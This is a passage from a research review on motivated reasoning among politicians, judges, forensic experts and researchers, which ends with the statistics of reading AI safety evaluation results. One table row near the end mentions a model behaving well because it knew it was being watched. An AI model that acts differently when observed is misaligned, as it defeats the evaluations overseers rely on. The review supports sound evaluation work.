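The councillors first said how strongly they preferred public or private provision. They then saw how many satisfied and dissatisfied users each of two suppliers had, and had to say which supplier performed better. As in Kahan's table, they had to compare rates, which were 84% satisfied for one supplier and 75% for the other. The suppliers were called A and B for some councillors, while others were told that one was public and the other private.

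Between 73% and 77% of councillors chose correctly when the labels were A and B, and their views on privatisation made no difference. When the labels were "public" and "private", accuracy depended heavily on those views. Among councillors with the strongest preferences, between 84% and 98% were right when the supplier they favoured was better, and between 38% and 61% when it was worse. The Behavioural Insights Team, which advises governments, reports that among the strongest supporters of public services, 92% were right when a public school did better and 56% when a private school did.

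Those figures describe the ends of the scale, and a typical councillor was less biased. The pattern was statistically clear in three of the four comparisons and in the same direction in the fourth (*p* = 0.118). The public showed a similar bias about schools but not about roads, and the difference between politicians and the public could easily be due to chance.

The unlabelled tables are a stronger check than Kahan's skin-cream table, because the topic and the numbers stay the same and only two words change. But the labels can affect answers through prior knowledge as well as loyalty. A councillor who knows the local public schools are good might doubt a table in which a private school does better. The team asked for a judgement based only on the figures provided, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

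### More evidence made the gap wider

All the councillors also compared two providers of rehabilitation for injured patients. Some saw results for one type of injury, some for three and some for five. For every injury, about 83% of patients recovered with the better provider and 75% with the other, so every additional result favoured the same provider. The team expected the additional evidence to overcome the councillors' preferences.

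The extra evidence had the opposite effect. When the private provider was better, the gap in accuracy between councillors at the two ends of the scale grew from 28 percentage points with one set of results to 50 with five. Accuracy rose from 77% to 92% among those who welcomed the result and hardly changed among those who did not. Kahan thought numeracy had the same effect on Americans.

The finding is fragile because only the comparison between one set of results and five was statistically significant, and only when the private provider was better. The estimates were similar when the public provider was better, but chance could explain them. The extra results did not clearly change how biased members of the public were.

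It is unclear why more evidence should widen the gap. The team suggests that five sets of results may overload readers, who then fall back on what they already believe, or that more unwelcome results may give readers a stronger motive to resist them. Prior belief alone does not explain the finding well, because readers who start out with sensible doubts should become less doubtful as more results point the same way, if they read the results correctly. If the finding holds for regulators, an evaluator who adds tests to answer their doubts would mostly persuade those who already agreed.

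### Politicians who have to justify an answer

In the simulated trial that Kunda described, people reasoned better when they expected to defend their verdict. Politicians constantly defend their decisions, so the habit might improve their reasoning too. Christensen and Moynihan (2024), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, tested this by giving 889 Danish councillors and 2,109 members of the public satisfaction figures for two suppliers of elder care. They warned some participants that they would have to write up to three lines defending their answer to someone who disagreed.

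The table gives the predicted percentage of correct answers among people whose views lay at the ends of the scale.

| Readers | Welcome | Unwelcome | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors | 92 | 57 | 35 |
| Councillors who had to justify their answer | 98 | 44 | 54 |
| Public | 83 | 32 | 51 |
| Public who had to justify their answer | 81 | 47 | 34 |

The requirement made councillors more biased and probably made the public less biased, although the evidence for the effect on the public is weak (*p* = 0.09). The difference between the two effects was statistically significant.

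In a separate experiment in 2016, Christensen and Moynihan hid the figures behind boxes on a screen and timed how long councillors kept the boxes open. Councillors who had to justify their answer spent 29 seconds on the figures, compared with 24 for those who did not. If the requirement had the same effect in the first experiment, the councillors there worked harder too, and the extra effort went into defending a conclusion. McKenna and Dunning found no link between effort and bias among ordinary Americans, so the purpose of the effort may matter more than the amount.

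Practice in politics may explain the difference. Councillors in their first year of office showed no effect, and the increase in bias came from those who had served for at least five years. These experienced councillors tended to cite the satisfaction figures when the figures suited them, and otherwise wrote more often about something else, such as fairness or staff training. Among the public, the requirement helped the most politically interested people most, although they might be expected to resemble politicians. The researchers did not plan these comparisons, so the results are only suggestive.

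The instructions may also have encouraged bias, because participants had to say what they would emphasise "to persuade the other person that your evaluation is correct". According to Williams's theory, people who must argue for a conclusion come to believe it. The experiment provides little evidence about regulators who must instead explain a decision, including the evidence against it, to a neutral reviewer.

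The two Danish studies are also not fully independent. Both surveyed the same 2,445 councillors at the end of 2014, so many of the same politicians probably appear in both.

### Judges on questions of law

Judges provide the best evidence that training can protect a professional from political bias. In *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues gave two legal problems to 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Each problem required interpreting an ambiguous law and came in two versions that differed only in a legally irrelevant detail.

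In the first problem, a group had left 400 reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve, where the law forbade depositing "junk" or "other debris". The group was helping people who were crossing the border illegally in one version, and building a fence to keep them out in the other. In the second problem, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning centre, which supported abortion rights in one version and opposed abortion in the other. The question was whether the officer had to know that the leak was illegal to be guilty.

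The researchers sorted people by values rather than party, using the same two scales as Connor's team. Among members of the public who favoured hierarchy and individualism, 77% found that the aid workers had broken the law, but 41% found that the fence builders had. Among those who favoured equality and community, the figures were 52% for the aid workers and 74% for the fence builders. Most judges found no violation in either version, whatever their values.

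Averaged over both problems, members of the public were 22 percentage points (±6) more likely to find a violation when that outcome suited their values. The estimate was 12 points (±14) for law students, 2 points (±14) for lawyers and −5 points (±12) for judges. The negative figure means a slight lean against the judges' own side. The gap between the public and the judges was 27 points (±14), which is unlikely to be due to chance.

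"No detectable bias" still leaves room for some. Kahan and colleagues asked how much better the judges' result fits no bias than a small one. With a standard error of 6 points, the likelihood of an estimate of −5 when the true bias is *b* points is proportional to:

exp[−(−5 − *b*)² / (2 × 6²)]

This equals 0.71 for *b* = 0, 0.25 for *b* = 5 and 0.04 for *b* = 10. The result is therefore about three times as likely with no bias as with a bias of 5 points, and about 16 times as likely with no bias as with a bias of 10. (The article gives ratios of 2.7 and 20.) This is strong evidence against a bias half as large as the public's, but weak evidence against a small one.

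The researchers favor the explanation that legal training teaches people what to look for, much as an experienced chess player notices the important features of a position without going through every move. On this view, a trained lawyer reading about the water containers thinks at once about what counts as debris and hardly notices who left them there. The legal theorist Karl Llewellyn called this ability "situation sense". Since lawyers resisted bias about as well as judges, their shared training seems a more likely cause than experience as a judge, although the comparison between the two groups is imprecise.

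### How far the judges' protection extends

Kahan and his co-authors concluded that this protection does not extend beyond professional questions. Judges and lawyers divided along the same lines as everyone else when asked how dangerous climate change and legal marijuana were.

But that comparison changes the task as well as the subject. The judges had to apply a rule to given facts on the legal questions, but they only gave an opinion on climate change and marijuana, which might reflect what they had read over the years. They did not have to interpret a study of either subject, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have read one fairly.

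In an earlier experiment, which Kahan and colleagues describe, Redding and Reppucci asked judges and law students to decide whether a court should admit evidence about whether the death penalty deters crime. Only the students' rulings followed their politics. When the question was whether the death penalty was constitutional, both groups' rulings did. Kahan's team thinks this result need not be bias, because constitutional questions require moral judgements on which fair-minded judges can differ.

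Studies of real court decisions are less reassuring. Banuri and colleagues cite research by Cass Sunstein showing that the same American judges vote more ideologically when they sit with colleagues appointed by the same party than when the panel is mixed. Kahan's team replies that such studies exaggerate bias because cases are more likely to reach a judgment when the law is unclear. This is a fair objection to comparing judges with each other, but it does not easily explain why the same judge votes differently with different colleagues. The judges in the experiment worked alone on invented cases and knew they were in a study of legal reasoning, which may have made them try harder to be impartial.

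### Whether other professions get the same protection

Professional training did not seem to protect development staff from bias within their own field. Economists were about 7 points more accurate than their colleagues, but when the table's subject changed from skin cream to the minimum wage, they lost about as much accuracy as everyone else, and so did staff who worked on poverty.

Law may be unusual in training people to ignore who the parties are. Economists learn to estimate a policy's effects, but they can still favour a particular policy while doing so. Lawyers also practise on problems much like the two in the experiment, whereas few economists regularly work with tables designed to mislead them. Either difference could explain why the lawyers resisted bias and the economists did not, but no experiment has compared the two professions on the same task.

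Migchelbrink, Raymaekers and colleagues (2024), in *Public officials' motivated reasoning and their interpretation of policy information*, adapted the Danish design for the government policy staff of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. This population of 1,556 career officials ranges from policy experts to team managers. The officials interpreted the information well, and the experiment gave only "limited support" for motivated reasoning. Hints that an issue was politically sensitive made no detectable difference. The Flemish government puts a lot of weight on evidence-based policy, so these officials may have had unusually strong reasons to be accurate.

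Other evidence on officials is mixed. Migchelbrink and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lerusse and Van de Walle, which found local officials about as biased as local politicians when choosing between local and outside suppliers. They also cite a 2019 study in which Danish high-school teachers showed motivated reasoning about performance data. A person's job therefore does not reliably predict whether they will interpret evidence fairly.

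The newest experiment suggests that some expertise protects people more widely than legal training seems to. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested 71 of the analysts who estimate dangers such as floods, pandemics and war for one European government. Fifty-six gave usable answers, more than half of all such analysts in the country. The researchers compared them with 118 master's students in related subjects.

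The study measured confirmation bias, here the habit of testing an idea by looking only for evidence that would support it. In each round of questions, the students showed the bias on at least 45% of items on average and the analysts on at least 35%. The researchers expected the analysts to have an advantage only on questions about national risks, but the analysts did as well on unrelated questions as on those about national risks. Age, education and earlier knowledge of cognitive biases did not explain the difference between the two groups.

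A 40-minute training session then reduced the bias in both groups. It included an exercise, based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, about the danger of looking only at confirming evidence. Everyone received the training, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing similar questions twice.

The analysts in this experiment had no reason to prefer one answer over another. Someone can be good at testing neutral ideas and still go easy on a result that suits an employer. Heerma van Voss and colleagues also found that most participants thought they were less biased than the average person, and that this belief was unrelated to how biased they were. An evaluator's confidence in their own fairness is therefore weak evidence that they are fair.

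### Skill and bias within these groups

None of these experiments included a full numeracy test. They show that groups with above-average skill or experience can be biased, but not that skill increases their bias. Showing that would require comparing more and less skilled people within a group.

The staff in Banuri and colleagues' study took the three-question version of the Cognitive Reflection Test and got 1.75 right on average. The judges in Kahan's study did not take it, but the article on that study cites a separate sample of 250 state judges who averaged 1.23, compared with about 0.65 for the general public. The staff were biased about wages even though they scored higher than the sampled judges, and the judges in Kahan's study showed no bias about the law. The tasks differ too much for this to count as evidence that reflection causes bias.

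Among the development staff, each additional correct answer on the test raised the chance of reading the table correctly by about 5 percentage points. The researchers used the score only to adjust their other estimates, and did not report whether views on redistribution had more influence on high scorers. By a rough conversion of the published coefficients, each correct answer added about 7 points when the data showed a higher minimum wage helping the poor, but only about 2 when they showed it hurting them. The staff leaned slightly towards equality, so more of them probably welcomed the first result, and the difference hints at the pattern that motivated numeracy predicts.

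This evidence is thin. Many of the staff had middling views or leaned the other way, so neither result was welcome to everyone who read it. The value of a correct answer also differed between the two skin-cream tables, at about 7 and 5 points, although nobody had a reason to prefer either. About 1,860 people with complete data read the minimum-wage table, so a direct test of the interaction would be worth running.

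### The pressures on regulators

These experiments gave participants little to gain or lose, whereas a regulator's conclusion can lead to a lawsuit, a complaint from a minister or the end of a career. Recent work on those pressures is mainly argument. Wagner (2025), a law professor at the University of Texas, maintains that the American legal system itself pushes agency scientists towards bias. Staff can expect most lawsuits over their work to come from one side. Political officials also choose the outside scientists who review that work, often without disclosing how.

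Under that kind of pressure, a scientist could read every table correctly and still write a cautious report. Anonymous surveys would miss this, because respondents don't risk being sued over their answers. Banuri and his co-authors describe a similar problem in their own field, where policy staff are often good at finding sympathetic reviewers and burying doubtful assumptions in footnotes and appendices.

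Regulators can also resist good news. Padilla (2025), in *The Psychology of Competition Agencies*, argues that the agencies that police mergers and monopolies discount evidence against their beliefs because accepting it would be uncomfortable. He thinks software for weighing evidence systematically could help, as long as it accounts for uncertainty and the agency revises it regularly. But he adds that the agencies' pessimism may benefit consumers overall while harming companies that have obeyed the rules. An AI regulator who was slow to believe reassuring test results might do similar good, but harm developers whose models were safe.

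## Studies of experts who analyse data with a stake in the answer

Participants in the gun-control experiment and its successors received a finished table, but the people who write AI evaluation reports decide what goes into the table, including which tests to run, which failures to count and which older model to use for comparison. A stake in the result can influence any of these decisions, and a reader cannot correct for that influence by doing the arithmetic carefully.

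Researchers have studied whether a stake in the answer influences experts in courtrooms, social science and medicine. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that assigned the stake at random. In the other studies, people chose their own politics or sponsors chose their own studies, so a stake may be correlated with a favourable finding without causing it.

### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

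American lawyers hire psychologists to estimate how dangerous an offender is, and the two sides' experts often disagree. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) describes a study of 23 Texas trials in which the prosecution's experts scored offenders about one standard deviation higher on psychopathy than the defence's experts did. But lawyers may pick experts who already lean their way. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) points out that studies of real cases cannot explain why experts are partial. In Neal's survey of 206 forensic psychologists, 9% said they would take a death-penalty case only from the defence, and opponents of the death penalty were more likely to give this answer.

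Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, studied experts whom lawyers had not chosen. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two risk-assessment tools, on condition that they came back to score offenders' files for $100 each. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people trained and 108 returned. Each met for 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. Everyone then scored the same three old cases, and some scored a fourth. Only four people guessed that the job was not real.

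One tool was the Psychopathy Checklist, which is scored from 0 to 40, with 30 as the usual cutoff for psychopathy. In all three main cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The experts had been randomly assigned to a side and scored identical files, so the difference must come from which side they thought had hired them.

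The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. In 29% of these pairings, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce such a gap less than 3% of the time. That comparison overstates the bias, because the experts also disagreed a lot for other reasons. If scores follow a bell curve and the average gap is three points, a rate of 29% implies that scores within each side had a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. Without bias, that much variation would still produce such a gap in about 13% of pairings. By this rough calculation, working for opposite sides slightly more than doubled the rate of such gaps.

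The other tool, the Static-99, relies mostly on facts such as the offender's age and criminal record. According to Short, the gap on this tool was 0.14 to 0.42 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance, compared with 0.55 to 0.85 on the Psychopathy Checklist. Scoring rules that rely less on an expert's judgement may therefore reduce bias, although two tools are too few to establish this.

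The stake in this experiment was small, whereas a real expert may spend months working with the same lawyers and hope to be hired again. But not everyone showed the bias, Murrie says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. When the researchers later asked participants who was most vulnerable to it, public employees named private practitioners, and older experts named younger ones.

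Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case. They told each participant that the defence, the court or a lawyer on the accuser's side had hired them. Who hired them made no detectable difference to how credible participants found the child's statement, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against it than those on the accuser's side did. Half the participants had to compare rival explanations in a grid, a method designed for intelligence analysts, but this did not detectably reduce the bias.

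Most of these participants were not practising expert witnesses. Otzipka and Volbert also describe an experiment by another team in which letters from opposing sides produced no bias, so working for one side evidently does not always change an expert's verdict. A slanted choice of evidence can still matter when the verdict is fair, because other people may rely on the expert's summary instead of reading the whole file.

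### Seventy-one teams with the same data

Social scientists seldom have a client, but many care about the policies they study. In 2018 Nate Breznau and two colleagues invited researchers to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The 158 participants formed 71 teams, each of which reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, then extended the analysis however it thought best. All the teams had the same data, but their 1,253 estimates varied widely. Each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population cut support for welfare programmes by 7 percentage points at the 10th percentile of the estimates, and raised it by 5 at the 90th.

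Before the analysis, the researchers said whether they wanted their country's immigration laws tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used those answers to check whether teams' preferences were linked to their results. The estimates below are percentage-point changes in support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share.

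| Team's view of immigration | Teams | Average estimate | Adjusted difference from moderate teams | Reviewers' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 31 | +1.4 | +2.7 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.8 | 0 | +0.35 |
| Unfavourable | 9 | −1.9 | −5.7 | +0.03 |

Before adjustment, the teams at the two extremes differed by only about 3 points. The difference rose to 8.5 points (standard error 3.1, *p* = 0.008) after Borjas and Breznau allowed for each team's size, experience, statistical skill and academic disciplines. It changed little when they also allowed for whether researchers had expected the hypothesis to be true. If the link is real, it therefore probably reflects what the researchers wanted as well as what they expected.

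The original team had concluded from the same data that "researcher characteristics do not explain outcome variance". Its preferred analysis compared researchers with different views who had made the same choices about method. Borjas and Breznau argue that this hides the effect of researchers' views, which influence results through those choices. Comparing smokers and non-smokers with equally damaged lungs would likewise hide much of the harm from smoking. The objection is sound whatever the data turn out to show.

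Five choices accounted for about two-thirds of the adjusted difference, including whether to measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad or by each year's net arrivals, and whether to use every available country. No single choice mattered much, but some combinations gave strongly negative results. Only teams with unfavourable views used the most negative combinations, and only teams with favourable views used the most positive ones.

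Other participants scored each team's method without seeing its results, and on average they gave the highest scores to teams with moderate views. Strong views may have led to worse research, or the reviewers may have preferred conventional methods, which tended to reproduce the earlier finding of no effect. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that an unusual method could be closer to the truth.

The data do not show how teams arrived at their methods. A team may have tried several analyses and stopped at one that supported an appealing story. This would resemble Kahan's account of the numerate reader who stops at a convenient answer, except that the team may have done every calculation correctly. Borjas and Breznau warn that AI could make it much easier to search for an analysis that gives the answer a researcher wants.

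### The dispute over four teams

Within months, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) challenged the finding in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They reproduced the published numbers but concluded that the link was a statistical artefact. Their main objection is to the adjustment for academic discipline, without which the difference between teams is small.

The adjustment gives each combination of disciplines its own average. If only one team combines an economist with a psychologist, that team alone determines the average for its combination. The model then fits the team's average perfectly whatever its members think about immigration, so the team contributes nothing to the estimated effect of ideology. According to Auspurg and Brüderl, this happened to four teams, whose combined 80 estimates contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl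 grouped the disciplines so that these teams counted, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also lost significance when they measured and weighted the results as the original team had.

Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*. They deny that there was a coding error and say the critics have presented no new evidence that would require them to correct their conclusions. Borjas and Breznau had already described the work as exploratory, with a small sample and wide margins of error.

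Both sides have tried many alternative models. Borjas and Breznau found an effect in 88% of 883 models, using a lenient threshold of *p* < 0.10. The critics ran 84 models and found no significant effect in 81 of them, according to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that sides with them. Both results depend on which models each side thought reasonable enough to include, so they can't simply be tallied as evidence for and against the finding.

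The result disappears when four of the 71 teams are counted, so it is weak evidence for ideological bias even if their treatment was a defensible choice rather than an error. The study doesn't rule out bias, though, because with only nine teams on one side it could easily miss a moderate effect.

A commenter on the blog post raised a different problem. Some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will weaken support for welfare programmes, so a result that one supporter of immigration welcomes may disappoint another. Borjas and Breznau used people's views on immigration to infer which results they would welcome, much as Kahan and colleagues had used people's politics.

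### Economists' politics and their estimates

Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024), in *Political Language in Economics*, looked for a similar pattern in published research. They identified some economists' politics from campaign donations and petitions, then trained a program to predict those politics from the wording of the economists' articles. They could then estimate the political leanings of many economists who had never donated to a campaign or signed a petition.

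The researchers compared economists' politics, as predicted from their writing, with 237 of their estimates of quantities that matter for policy, such as the effect of a minimum wage on employment. Economists whose writing seemed more conservative tended to report numbers that favoured conservative policies. The researchers found no such link for 262 estimates with little political relevance, such as the value of a recreational area. This makes it less likely that conservative economists tend to get higher or lower numbers on every subject.

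A tax example shows how much this could matter. One formula for the best tax rate on top earners is:

top rate = 1 / (1 + 1.5*e*)

Here *e* measures how strongly top earners' taxable income responds to tax. If *e* is 0.20, the formula gives a rate of 77%, and if *e* is 0.44, it gives 60%. Jelveh and colleagues predict this difference between the most left-wing and most right-wing authors in this area. Their prediction comes from a fitted trend, so individual economists could differ by much more or less.

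The link also depends heavily on the program's predictions. For the 46 estimates whose authors had known politics, the link ran in the same direction but could easily have been due to chance. Across 324 versions of the main analysis, 93% showed a positive link, but only 29% showed one that was statistically significant on its own.

An economist's findings may also have shaped their politics. Someone who repeatedly finds that taxes discourage work has a reason to become more conservative. Jelveh and colleagues tested this by predicting politics only from the first half of each author's papers, and the link between politics and findings remained. This weakens the alternative explanation but doesn't rule it out, because early papers may already reflect what an economist has learned from evidence. People with different politics may also choose different methods for honest reasons. The researchers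 tentatively favour the explanation that political preferences influence findings, "consciously or not", but do not claim to have shown it.

### Companies that pay for drug trials

Money is a more obvious stake than politics, and there is far more evidence about it. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review, covers 75 papers that compared drug and medical-device studies according to who had paid for them.

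| Outcome | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 times as often | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

For example, if half of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate quality and the evidence on overall conclusions as low quality.

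The reviewers write that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but no one assigned sponsors at random. A company has most reason to pay for a large trial when a drug has done well in small ones, so even honest company trials might succeed more often. A company can also compare its drug with a weak competitor, which would make the choice of question misleading even if everyone analysed the data fairly.

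Standard measures of research quality did not explain why sponsored studies had more favourable results. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of these measures and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. A reader who checked only whether a trial had followed good procedures would therefore have missed the cause.

Selection explains the last row of the table less convincingly, because that row compares each study's conclusions with its own results. If conclusions matched results in 90% of independent studies, they would match in about 75% of sponsored ones. The evidence comes from only six papers, and it cannot distinguish motivated reasoning from deliberate salesmanship, since a company's researchers might understand a disappointing result and still write a favourable conclusion. Some disputes over AI developers'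 reports likewise concern the step from test results to a judgement about risk.

### Checking surprising results more carefully

Analysts can treat results unequally even when they have no preference between them. In *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) gave applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation a programming task in which it was easy to make a simple mistake. For some applicants, chosen at random, the mistake produced a result they would expect, and for others it produced a surprising one.

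Ferman and Finamor report that job applicants were 20% more likely to catch the mistake when the result was surprising. The applicants had a good reason to be accurate, because they wanted the job, and no obvious reason to prefer either result. Expectations alone can therefore leave more mistakes in unsurprising results. This makes the studies of ideology and sponsorship harder to interpret, because economists and drug companies often expect the results they want.

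Experts may also judge other people's methods by the results. Borjas and Breznau describe an experiment in which Norwegian researchers assessed a fictional study of relations between majority and minority groups. Everyone saw the same design, but the conclusion varied at random, and researchers rated the design more highly when the conclusion suited left-liberal views. In a 1975 experiment, left-leaning psychologists preferred a paper that found student protesters to be psychologically healthier than other students over an otherwise identical paper that found the opposite. Both experiments found among professionals the kind of double standard that Lord, Ross and Lepper found in their death-penalty study. Neither shows whether the reviewers objected to a result because they disliked it or because they had good reason to find it implausible.

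### Why these studies cannot isolate the effect of skill

Economists, social scientists and clinical researchers are almost certainly more numerate than the general public, and forensic psychologists are trained to use statistical tools. The forensic experiment therefore shows that professional skill does not reliably prevent bias, as the experiment with World Bank staff also suggested. The studies of ideology and sponsorship provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Like the experiments with officials, these studies cannot show whether skill adds to bias, because no less skilled group did the same work.

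In the formula from the start of this report, *c* is the bias of less numerate people and *d* is the change in bias that comes with numeracy. A study of experts can estimate only the sum of the two. A 10-point gap among experts could mean that *c* is 5 and *d* is 5, so skill doubled the bias, or that *c* is 20 and *d* is −10, so skill halved it.

Pacific Standard reported that differences in scores in the forensic experiment were unrelated to the experts' experience or specialty. This does not support the idea that expertise increases bias. However, years of practice are a poor measure of numeracy, and about 50 people on each side are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

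Borjas and Breznau measured their researchers' statistical skill. They used it to adjust their estimates and to identify each team's most senior member, but their article reports no test of whether ideology mattered more among the skilled teams. Their data are public, so someone could run that test, but it would have very little statistical power. If the teams were split into two equal groups by skill, the difference between the groups' gaps would have a standard error of about 6.2 points, roughly double the 3.1 points for the overall gap. That difference would have to exceed about 12 points to be statistically significant. With an average gap of 8.5 points, this would require a gap of about 14.5 points among the more skilled teams and 2.5 among the others.

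## How AI evaluation results differ from the gun-control table

A company testing a safeguard on its AI agent could easily get the same four numbers that Kahan and colleagues used. In this invented example, each run is one attempt at a task, and a violation is any action the company's rules forbid.

| | No violation | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| With the safeguard | 223 | 75 |
| Without the safeguard | 107 | 21 |

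The agent broke the rules in 75 of 298 runs with the safeguard (25.2%) and in 21 of 128 runs without it (16.4%), so the safeguard looks harmful. As with the skin cream, both shortcuts suggest that the safeguard works.

Participants in the gun-control experiment could only choose between two statements. An engineer who gets this table at work can analyze it further, such as by calculating a margin of error for the gap between the two rates. The gap is 8.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 16.9.

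The engineer can also ask whether the runs were independent. Suppose the testers wrote about 43 tasks and had the agent attempt each one ten times. Attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike, so they carry less information than attempts at ten different tasks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction for this to AI safety tests:

effective number of runs = actual number / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

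Here *m* is the number of attempts per task and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten attempts per task and a *ρ* of 0.1, the 426 runs are worth only about 224. The interval then stretches from about −2 to +20 points, and the result is no longer statistically significant. (This assumes that the two groups of runs used different tasks. Using the same tasks in both groups would usually make the comparison more precise.)

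A reader could also reasonably ask whether the safeguard made violations easier to detect. Someone who likes the safeguard has more reason to ask such questions than someone who thinks it slows the agent down. In the gun-control task, extra work led to one correct answer, but with an evaluation result it leads to a range of defensible conclusions.

### No violations in 300 runs

Suppose a model completes 300 test runs without a violation. If its true violation rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that the result does not rule out with 95% confidence:

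(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

A result with no violations is therefore compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%, or 10,000 per million uses. With fewer runs, the true rate could be much higher. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tested agents on office tasks, many of them only eight times each. For a task with no damage in eight runs, it gives a 95% interval that reaches 36.9% and uses the careful label "no damage observed".

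The usual formula for an error bar fails here because it depends on √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*], which is zero when the observed rate is zero. A developer who applied it would report a rate of 0% with no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that standard error bars are usually much too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), "95%" intervals from a popular resampling method contained the true value only 69% of the time on tests with 15 right-or-wrong items, while intervals from an older formula, the Wilson interval, contained it 96% of the time.

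A clean test result is good evidence against common violations but almost no evidence about rare ones. By Kaur's method, 300 clean runs are about 4.5 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.16 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%. Supporters of releasing the model can truthfully say that it passed every run, while opponents can truthfully say that the result is consistent with 10,000 violations per million uses.

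The same is true of a single violation. A model might break the rules once in 520 prompts, the size of the widely used test set AdvBench. By Kaur's figures, this result favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by almost 7 to 1, because a 1% rate would be expected to produce about five violations. If the choice is between 0.05% and 0.1%, the same result favours the higher rate by about 1.5 to 1.

Readers can also disagree about how much evidence is enough. Kaur calculates the amount from how bad each of the two mistakes would be relative to the other. Suppose two regulators both start with even odds that a model's violation rate is 1% rather than an acceptable 0.5%. One thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and needs 915 prompts without a violation before approving it. The other thinks it is ten times as bad and needs 458. After 500 prompts without a violation,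 they should reach opposite decisions, although they agree about the data and neither has reasoned incorrectly. If both rates are a hundred times lower, the first regulator needs about 92,000 prompts.

A stake in the outcome could affect this judgement too. A manager with a release date to meet has a reason to think that delay is expensive, and arithmetic cannot show whether that belief came from the evidence or the deadline.

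### From 3 violations in 100 to 8

Suppose an old model broke the rules in 3 of 100 runs and its replacement did so in 8 of 100. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to +11. It is true both that the change is "not significant" and that the violation rate "nearly tripled". But "nearly tripled" doesn't show that the change is only five runs, and a reader told only that it is "not significant" wouldn't know that an increase of 10 points would fit the data about as well as no increase.

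Even if the true rates were 3% and 8%, a test of this size would find a significant difference only about a third of the time. An 80% chance of finding one would take about 320 runs per model. Comparing rates of rarer violations takes many more. Kaur calculates that a test needs 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.5% and 1%. AdvBench's 520 prompts give a chance of about 23%, so a developer who relied on them would usually find no significant difference between two such models, even though one's rate is twice the other's.

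Whether two models differ significantly also depends on what their scores are supposed to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two meanings. A score can describe how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, or how well it would do on all similar questions. The second has a wider interval because the test contains only a sample of those questions. When NIST analysed results from 22 leading models, some pairs differed significantly in the first sense but not in the second. For those pairs, a reader could choose the meaning that supports the conclusion they prefer.

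Long reports also give readers a way to dismiss unwelcome results. If a developer runs 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level on a model that has not changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference. A reader could therefore reasonably attribute one alarming result among 20 to chance. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) gives a 95% interval for every gap and notes that the intervals are not adjusted for the number of comparisons.

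Kahan and colleagues could mark an answer about the gun-control table as wrong. If a reader of an AI evaluation report described a rise from 3 to 8 as "not significant" or said the figure had "nearly tripled", a researcher could not mark either description wrong. Bias would show up only as inconsistency, for example if a reader called that rise "not significant" but celebrated a fall from 8 to 3 as "a cut of more than 60%".

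### Five reasons to discount a result

The table lists five reasons besides sampling error to doubt a test, with invented examples of how either side could use each one.

| Ground for doubt | Someone who wants a release | Someone who wants to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model showed its full ability | "Real attackers would never put in this much effort." | "Better prompts and tools would have got more out of it." |
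| Whether it recognised the test | "It misbehaved because the scenario was obviously fictional." | "It behaved because it knew it was being watched." |
| Whether test items were in its training data | "It memorised the answers and lacks the skill." | "It memorised the refusals and will fail on new prompts." |
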